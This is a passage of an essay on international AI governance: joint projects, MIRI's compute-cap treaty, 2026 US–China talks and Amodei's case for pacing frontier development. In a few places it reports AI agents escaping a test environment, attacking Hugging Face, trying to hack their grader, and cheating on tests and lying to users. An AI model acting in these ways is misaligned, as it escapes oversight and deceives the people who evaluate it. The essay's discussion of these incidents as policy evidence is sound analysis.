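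Brundage's plan depends much more on rivals. He wants the United States to lead from the start, joined by its closest intelligence partners and countries important to chipmaking, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Members would first build secure chips and data centres, then share safety research and agree on rules for going further. They would pool what they know about making AI more capable only after that, because a thief could otherwise steal the combined knowledge. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have signed.

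Small steps limit the damage from a betrayal, and each one gives some evidence about the other side. But a member could still contribute a little as cover for a secret project, and Brundage himself worries that such a country could use its votes to slow the collaboration while it caught up. He thinks members cannot put off the question of China for long, and suggests that a transparent first stage and a shared fear of catastrophe might bring both powers in. He admits that they have little or no trust in each other.

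Hausenloy and colleagues combine the ban with incentives for states to join. MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific systems, for example in medicine, and share the discoveries with every signatory at almost no extra cost. States that stayed out would face controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them. The plan would start with bans in the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development, and a treaty would follow. The proposal leaves political feasibility aside, which is a large omission because almost everything else in it depends on the ban. *Taking control* (2023), which contains a similar plan, states this dependence directly, arguing that a worldwide compute cap would allow MAGIC to do its research without entering a race.

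The United States might also need persuading. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition first and then bargain, for instance by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines. Its argument depends on what American leaders believe about the projection. If they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, the main attraction of a joint project is sharing the costs. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will give up almost anything to stay ahead, but their allies will also have far more reason to carry out extreme threats. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, although it expects them to see AI as closer to electricity.

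At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major company agreed, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he answered. He said he had always hoped that, as AGI came near, the best researchers would work together in something like an international CERN and take the last steps with scientific rigour, helped by philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

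In a newsletter reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), the writer Robert Wright called Hassabis's answer easy to give, because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. That is fair, and Hassabis committed himself to nothing. Still, his answer means that the head of a leading developer saw the lack of an agreement, not the value of racing, as the obstacle.

### Sharing control

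A joint project would concentrate the power that Katzke and Futerman fear in a national one, so its advocates must assume that shared control prevents domination. CERN gives every member state one vote on its council, which decides by simple majority, so no country can run it alone. Chatham House thinks this could protect an AI laboratory from capture by companies as well as by states. The rule has worked for particle physics, but a government that lost a vote about superintelligence might be giving up its security rather than an experiment, and would be more tempted to ignore the result.

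Brundage would separate decisions about the technology from where it is held, as governments do when they regulate an electricity monopoly. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour and the acceptable level of risk, and people chosen at random might make some of the decisions. CFG prefers politicians to be openly in charge. Its board of national representatives would appoint the director and approve large training runs and releases, but stay out of daily work.

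Forethought's plan is the most concrete about what happens if the strongest member cheats. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions. Decisions on the AI's goals, release or deployment would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founding members, so the United States could block any of them but would need at least five other founders to pass one. Votes would do little to restrain a country that had seized the machines, so leaders of all the founding states would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and the full model could run only if two-thirds of them agreed.

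Nobody has tested such an arrangement at this scale, and Forethought proposes the split encryption only if it is technically feasible. If any founding government could use the switches alone, it could sabotage the project, but if several had to agree, a quick seizure might succeed before they did.

### Secrets and speed

Hausenloy and colleagues want the project housed in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, possibly in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups and accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and those who broke their secrecy agreements could go to prison. They cite the Manhattan Project, which hid its purpose from the public although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies still learned about it, and a joint project would have to admit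 citizens of rival states.

MAGIC needs secrecy partly because its safety research could be dangerous if outsiders obtained it. Its researchers would look for ways to make smaller models as capable as larger ones, and an outsider could use the same methods to make the largest models even more capable. The proposal would therefore let many countries join the ban but admit few scientists to the most advanced research, so most members would have to trust work they could not see.

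Brundage thinks the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, need the highest protection, but that keeping the whole project secret would do harm because other countries might see a hidden project as an attempt to race ahead. He would still divide knowledge of the algorithms among different teams so that no single defector could take all of it. He accepts that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

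By Seifert's account, the original CERN took about 26 months to get from the first proposal in 1949 to the agreement of eleven countries that gave the laboratory its name. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow about 150-fold in that time. Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid a new treaty by using an EU legal form called a Joint Undertaking. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, was set up this way and was operating ten months after it was proposed. It has since struggled to hire specialists, and had 36 staff at the end of 2023.

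How much a joint project's speed matters depends on whether anyone else is still building. A European competitor that took three years to start would be too far behind to catch up. MAGIC could take ten years and would only delay the benefits of AI, provided its ban held. The proposal calls for it to stop and wait whenever it cannot show that the next system is safe. Brundage's coalition is between these two, since it could slow down for as long as its lead over outsiders lasted. The project Forethought proposes would build faster at first, with larger training runs than companies could afford, to gain a lead that would let it be more cautious later. Forethought says it would gladly accept an earlier AGI in return for more control over when to stop. Anyone who values extra years of safety research more than that control will see this as a bad trade.

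### An inspection agency first

Many people who want international control would prefer a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. They argue that enforceable limits are the most urgent need, and that a new laboratory, however good its research, would leave every company free to keep racing. Founding an inspection agency would also be easier than merging OpenAI, Google and their Chinese rivals. Chatham House sees merit in a joint laboratory but suggests that the IAEA, or the bodies that oversee aviation and review climate science, may be better models. It also notes that a safety laboratory without frontier models of its own would depend on companies for access to theirs.

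Hausenloy and colleagues reply that checking finished systems comes too late, because a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training. But inspectors could monitor training too, so this argument supports stronger inspections as much as a joint project. A better reply is that members gain little besides safety from an agency that only forbids things. The IAEA has always helped countries use nuclear technology peacefully as well, and a joint project could offer similar help with AI.

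The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposes combining a joint project with international inspections. Only countries that accepted verifiable limits could import large numbers of chips, one joint facility would carry out frontier training, and an inspection agency would supervise the release of the facility's models. The nuclear precedent doesn't settle whether inspections or commitments should come first. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the agency's inspections a general duty. But states promised to disarm or forgo nuclear weapons long before anyone could check well whether they were keeping those promises.

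Whether an AI project needs inspections from the start should depend on its purpose. MAGIC would have an exclusive right to build advanced AI, and inspections would have to enforce that right, so it needs something like an IAEA from its first day. A safety laboratory or a European competitor could start without one, because neither tries to restrict what others build.

### A joint project as a monopoly

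Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat an international consortium as a variant of the monopoly strategy they reject. Forethought would not dispute the label, since it says that most of the gains come from a monopoly, in law or in practice, combined with limits on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. MAGIC is also designed as a monopoly. The label does not fit the safety laboratory, the European competitor or the middle-power partnership, because none of them would stop others from building.

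The objection that rivals would see a monopoly coming and attack it is strong against Forethought's version of the joint project. Forethought would not include China as a founding member, because it assumes Washington would refuse, but it would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for Beijing to join later. Countries that stopped frontier training would get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. This is close to the deal Aschenbrenner would offer, and Beijing would have the same reason to doubt it. A wide alliance might look more threatening to Beijing than the United States alone.

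The objection is much weaker if the main rivals join the project. China would have little reason to bomb a project that it helped to run, and its scientists could see how close the project was to superintelligence. But rivals would still have to trust a common authority with a decisive technology, which is the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Brundage thinks AI may fare better, because it began in private companies and because its supply chain is far more concentrated than that of nuclear weapons. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. This concentration would help members keep outsiders from competing, but it would not make the United States and China willing to share.

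## The argument for a halt or a cap on training compute

A halt asks rivals for less trust than a joint project, because they would only have to stop building and would never have to share what they had built. Scher and colleagues at MIRI share Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI may soon automate AI research, and conclude that governments should stop before that point. Their argument needs four further claims:

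- Nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligence.
- Building one anyway would be a disaster for the winner as well as the losers.
- Frontier training needs so many specialised chips that governments can police it.
- The United States and China can each come to prefer a mutual stop to a race.

### Whether anyone could win

Doubts about alignment come from how developers make these systems. An automated process sets a model's numerical weights, which can number in the trillions. No engineer can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved even much easier versions of the problem. Users can still coax models into producing forbidden material, and models cheat on tests and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. The hardest problems would probably appear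 only once AI was too capable for people to recover from a mistake.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes a newer example, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Incidents like this are good evidence that current training leaves gaps, but weaker evidence that the gaps would be fatal, since people noticed these failures and survived them.

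The claim that nobody wins has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version, which Bensinger put to Aschenbrenner, is that superintelligence built with present methods would kill its makers too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues also make the weaker claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more, so most put it lower. At 10%, the winner of a race would have a 90% chance of surviving, and a government that badly wants to win may accept the risk.

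Scher and colleagues also think most people would lose even if someone aligned a superintelligence, because between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. Katzke and Futerman raise the same worry about domestic power against a national project.

### Which states a halt would attract

To illustrate how a government might compare a race with a mutual halt, suppose it values extinction at 0, defeat at 4, a mutual halt at 10 and victory at 20. If q is its chance of winning and d is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone regardless of who builds it, the expected value of racing is (1 − d)(20q + 4(1 − q)).

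A government that sees even odds of winning prefers the halt if d is above about 17%. One that is 80% sure of winning prefers it only if d is above about 40%. One that puts its chance of winning at 20% prefers the halt even if superintelligence is perfectly safe.

The leading state is therefore the hardest to persuade, and a state that asks for a halt may seem to admit that it is behind. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators said Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

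Stopping alone is unattractive at any of these odds, because the rival would win and the danger would remain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries that was not enforced elsewhere might last no more than a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The agreement they propose therefore has to cover the world, and each side has to be able to check that the other is complying.

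### Limits on training

The draft agreement of November 2025 sets its limits in FLOP:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

GPT-4 took 8 to 40 times as much training compute as the main limit allows, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead and leave a margin for better algorithms. Arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers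 to scrap dozens of large warships.

A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle band would submit all its code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could allow only methods on an official list. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. An international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

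The draft's definition of training methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as better prompting. Much recent progress has come from these techniques, so existing models might become considerably more useful without any training run that exceeds the limit.

### Finding and watching the chips

Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, though it might affect a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had certified its destruction.

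The cut-off makes a large secret run very slow. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, and so about two years to perform 10^24. But they could reach the 10^23 limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks, or roughly seven months at a third of full speed. Someone with an openly released model and a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break that limit within months. The draft is much better at preventing the training of new frontier models than the modification of existing ones.

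Intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centres are already. Scher and colleagues would find smaller ones by combining sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because, as MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement notes, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on ASML's machines. Taiwan's position is delicate, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

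Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, because running an existing model is allowed but training a new one may not be. Devices built into chips might one day report this, but the technology is immature, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. A site that could not show what its chips were doing would have to shut down.

This is the strongest part of the plan because it relies on expensive chips made in a few factories. It works less well if developers learn to train one model across many small, distant clusters, so the draft also restricts research on distributed training.

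### Restricting research

Better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed limit, so the agreement also covers research that could bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide. This includes work on more efficient AI chips and on general training methods that need much less compute. The technical body would review some of this work and ban the rest. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they regret that they see no alternative.

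They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would watch for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approved. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War.

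Verifying a research ban is much harder than verifying a chip register, because an idea needs no building or power line and a researcher could work on one privately for years. The estimate of how many people to watch also assumes that people do the research, but a small team with a capable model might do what once took a large, visible laboratory.

### Government, enforcement and resumption

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. This reflects their power, and probably neither would accept less. But the council also approves surprise inspections, so under the draft's general rule either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly address this by having each country keep spying on the other. Checking compliance by the two states that matter most would therefore depend heavily on national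 intelligence services.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same thresholds but gives the council 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority could order a surprise inspection, so no country could veto one. The United States and China would have less reason to sign, since other countries could outvote them on matters of their own security.

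If a country broke the agreement, the others could restrict trade, freeze assets or go to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could attack the offending site with cyber or military weapons. They would have to explain the attack publicly, limit the damage and stop once the forbidden work ended. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

A country could withdraw from the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate while the other members made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. This is much stricter than an ordinary exit clause, and a government that expected a dispute might be reluctant to join.

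The halt has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest it could end once alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls against misuse. Development would then resume in one globally monitored project, so the halt could lead to something like MAGIC.

### Other proposed limits

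A 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap, which shares an author with MAGIC, has the same upper limit as MIRI's draft, 10^24 FLOP, but would regulate training from 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's lower limit. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate an inspection agency later. MIRI's draft adds the inspectors, registers and research controls that the earlier one left for future talks.

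*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for institutions that would prevent superintelligence for two decades. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes caps of 10^27 FLOP on training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second on running one. The second cap is about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's and about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so it would not have forbidden any training run known by mid-2026. A government could accept such a cap without giving up any existing product, but anyone who thinks current methods are already close to a dangerous system would consider it much too loose. The two caps differ so widely because no one has measured where the danger begins.

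### Force, breakout and the cost of waiting

Hendrycks and colleagues object that a moratorium without verification and a threat of force is toothless, and the MIRI draft provides both. It remains uncertain whether a nuclear power would bomb another's data centre over a treaty violation, a doubt that also applies to MAIM. But the draft sets the kind of early red line that David Abecassis wanted for MAIM, since an undeclared cluster of several hundred chips would already violate the treaty.

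Scher and colleagues take Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout seriously. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would protect best against it, because a cheating state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and hope that inspections and a willingness to act against violators will be enough. A state that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips, and other countries would have to disable them before it could complete the breakout.

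How long that would take depends on how far the best existing models are from superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues say is unclear. The distance shrinks each year that governments go without an agreement. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but warned that controls on training would not be enough once a model could automate much of AI research. Governments would then also have to police the running of models, which would be more intrusive. The warning is more pressing at the end of 2026 than when they wrote it, because models now do more of the research.

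People who want superintelligence soon object that delay also causes deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The most favourable assumption for building superintelligence quickly is that it would end all those deaths at once. On that assumption, and counting only people now alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If a halt removed a total risk of 10%, it would save more lives than it lost for about 13 years. A risk of that size would not justify the decades that Scher and colleagues think might be necessary.

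The result changes with a higher estimate of the risk, concern for future generations, or a more modest view of what superintelligence could cure. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's AI and could still build specialised systems, and that leaders could shorten the halt if alignment proved easier than expected. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

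Some people hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They accept that their plan could help authoritarian governments, since it tracks researchers and concentrates computing power in a few places, but they expect an unrestrained race to concentrate power far more.

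### What US–China diplomacy showed in 2026

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI. The May talks in Beijing on AI safeguards ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that officials held a first formal AI dialogue in September as part of the trade negotiations.

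At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments went further, agreeing to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Xinhua list in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). But Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such limits while his officials discussed them.

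Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. But the summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

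Even a detailed pledge of this kind would not be a step towards a compute cap, because it would govern who may launch an attack without limiting how models are trained. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

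These talks resemble parts of MIRI's suggested route to an agreement. That route begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country starts tracking its own chips. The countries then set up secure channels between officials, and later give each other advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel fits the second stage. Neither government has offered the other a register of chips or notice of a training run.

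The United States and China have shown in trade that they can make reciprocal commitments. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, though the leaders had not yet settled the details. A limit on training compute would be harder to verify than a tariff cut, which is visible at once, because neither country can yet see inside the other's data centres.

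Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that cooperation on AI does not require trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and has serious enough consequences to deter it. The two governments could start by agreeing on warning signs, such as unusual growth in compute use, that would oblige both to slow certain work. Each would still need a way to look inside the other's laboratories, but this approach is much less demanding than a halt.

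Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that Trump and Xi might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. The results so far fit that forecast. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they promised there to announce large training runs in advance, that would be the first restraint that each side could begin to check.

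## The argument for using a lead to slow down

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down without its rivals' agreement and still stay ahead, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. In 2026 several leaders of the American AI industry adopted this position under the name "pacing", which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to be able to slow down at the most dangerous stage, but only after it had built a two-year lead. Advocates of pacing think that stage has begun, and want to use up part of the lead the country already has.

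The best-known advocate of using a lead to slow down is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. His premises in 2024 were close to Aschenbrenner's. He now thinks AI is improving much faster than it was then, and takes this as a reason to go more slowly.

### Amodei's change of mind

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that powerful AI could do for health, economic development and peace. He also proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would stay ahead by scaling up quickly, securing its chip supply and denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would pressure its rivals with military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they were better off accepting its terms.

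In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) turned to the dangers of AI and doubted whether social and political institutions were mature enough for such power. His policy on chips did not change. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. He saw no reason to help China's AI industry during that period.

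By June, Amodei was complaining that governments moved too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He noted that in four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That month he asked the government to block dangerous models, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Days later, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

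Employees of the leading AI companies raised the issue of speed before their chief executives did, publishing an open letter in July 2026 that called for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nearly 1,400 people had signed it by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The letter asked for the means to slow down, chiefly ways for companies to prove they were keeping their promises, but did not propose a particular speed.

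On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their test environment, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

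He had also changed his mind about the value of extra time. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive, cheat or hack in any serious way. He thought studying alignment on them would be like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study the failures directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

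Amodei's other premises have barely changed. He still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, that developers can build it safely, and that an authoritarian state must not get there first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) therefore calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. He still wants to keep chips from China, but now partly to protect a lead that can be used to slow down.

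Faster progress would normally strengthen the argument for a race, because each month of lead would be worth more. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion because he also claims that safety research cannot keep up at the present speed but would catch up if it had time. The compute projection contains no information about whether this is true. He cites the summer's incidents, which are good evidence that companies are falling behind but much weaker evidence that a year or two would be enough to catch up.

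### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones. If American companies would reach some dangerous ability L months before Chinese companies, slowing down only the American companies can delay its first appearance by at most L months, because Chinese companies would still reach it on their original date.

Amodei puts L at "rarely more than 6-12 months", less than the year or two he would like, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The limit is a little looser if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, since a slower frontier gives them less to copy. To make the lead longer, Amodei wants to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, on remote use of American chips and on the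 theft or copying of models. Parekh reports that Amodei expects these measures to matter for three to five years.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even that would not be enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* forecast, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and so probably a deal with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to to avoid losing. Amodei and Lifland agree that the lead limits what one country can do, but they disagree about how much time alignment needs, which nobody has a good way to measure.

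### The proposals and their likely effect

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and its training methods as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
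- The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

For the second step, he prefers checkpoints based on what a model can do. For example, a model that could break out of ordinary test environments would need its alignment certified before release. For the third, by Parekh's account, he thinks a ban on AI for biological weapons is feasible, a shared speed limit on AI that improves AI is "just on the edge of possible", and a full pause is unlikely soon.

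Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei thinks companies could get round such limits more easily, and better algorithms would weaken them. But a checkpoint requires someone to judge whether a model is safe, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough for those judgements to go uncontested. Inspectors can count chips without having to judge a model's safety.

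In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to improve the abilities of later ones. This would slow the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion by delaying each generation's help in building the next.

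Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and will try a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the CEO calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

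The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure. It estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The gap arises because Anthropic has delayed one training run and not stopped its research, so its staff can go on improving their methods in the meantime. The group also modelled the waiting periods:

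| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027, for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the second row generously assumes that a law could take effect within weeks. A short wait after every model still has a larger effect than a longer delay to a single run, because the wait recurs with each generation.

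Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. Häggström compares developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, with Amodei offering to slow to 85 when they need to stop. Even six generations of models, each with a 14-day wait, would add only 84 days. The delay to pretraining looks better as a precaution, since the weeks went to security and alignment work on that model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the length of the delay.

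### Nine times the compute

Amodei measures the lead in months. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought in October, that this is the wrong measure. The United States is only a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much AI compute, which Parrack counts as a lead of several years. By pacing, he means running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while they continue to put AI to use. He assumes the safety case for pacing and asks whether it would harm American security.

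He first suggests that pacing may set companies back very little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks, though one company's experience over one summer doesn't show how many of them slower work would have prevented. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, China could take much of the research lead overnight.

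The rest of the argument converts compute into speed. More chips allow more experiments and more automated researchers at once, but research doesn't divide up perfectly. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. The two figures fit a simple rule, in which speed grows with the square root of compute:

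√3.5 ≈ 1.9

An American company could therefore match its rival's speed with 1/3.5, or 29%, of its own compute, and spend the rest on safety and security. If it used twice its rival's research compute, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% of its compute left over.

The United States could also put far more AI to work than China. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. China would have half a unit left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. If four American companies each used half a unit for their own research, the ratio would be 14. The nine-to-one starting ratio is also higher than the one Abecassis and colleagues found in October 2025, which was a little under five to one among known clusters. At five to one, the 17-fold advantage would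 fall to ninefold, which is still large.

Parrack addresses three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies stay separate. He says each leading American company could still match half of China's total compute with a small part of its own. If four equal companies shared the nine units, each would need 22% of its chips to match half of China's compute and 44% to match all of it.

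The second is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down. Pacing in Parrack's sense limits research but not chip purchases, so American compute could keep growing in the meantime. But if China could buy or make enough chips, the nine-to-one ratio would disappear and the argument would no longer hold. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a government choosing between strict enforcement and deals with Beijing, and expects something in between. Pacing therefore relies on a policy that Washington has not firmly adopted.

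The third is that the United States might misjudge its lead and let China get ahead. It could use its spare compute to recover from this mistake. A company that fell three months behind and then returned to full speed, at 1.9 times its rival's rate, would catch up in a little over three months. But that rate assumes both sides have equally capable AI, and a rival that was ahead would have better automated researchers. During an intelligence explosion, the spare compute might come into use too late.

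### The same advantage as a reason to press on

The same figures can also support racing. At 1.9 times its rival's speed, a company that used all its compute would gain about 0.9 months of lead every month. Starting from a lead of 6 to 12 months, it would reach Aschenbrenner's two years in 13 to 20 months. An advocate of racing can argue that if China is likely to make enough good chips of its own within three to five years, the leading country should use its compute advantage before it shrinks.

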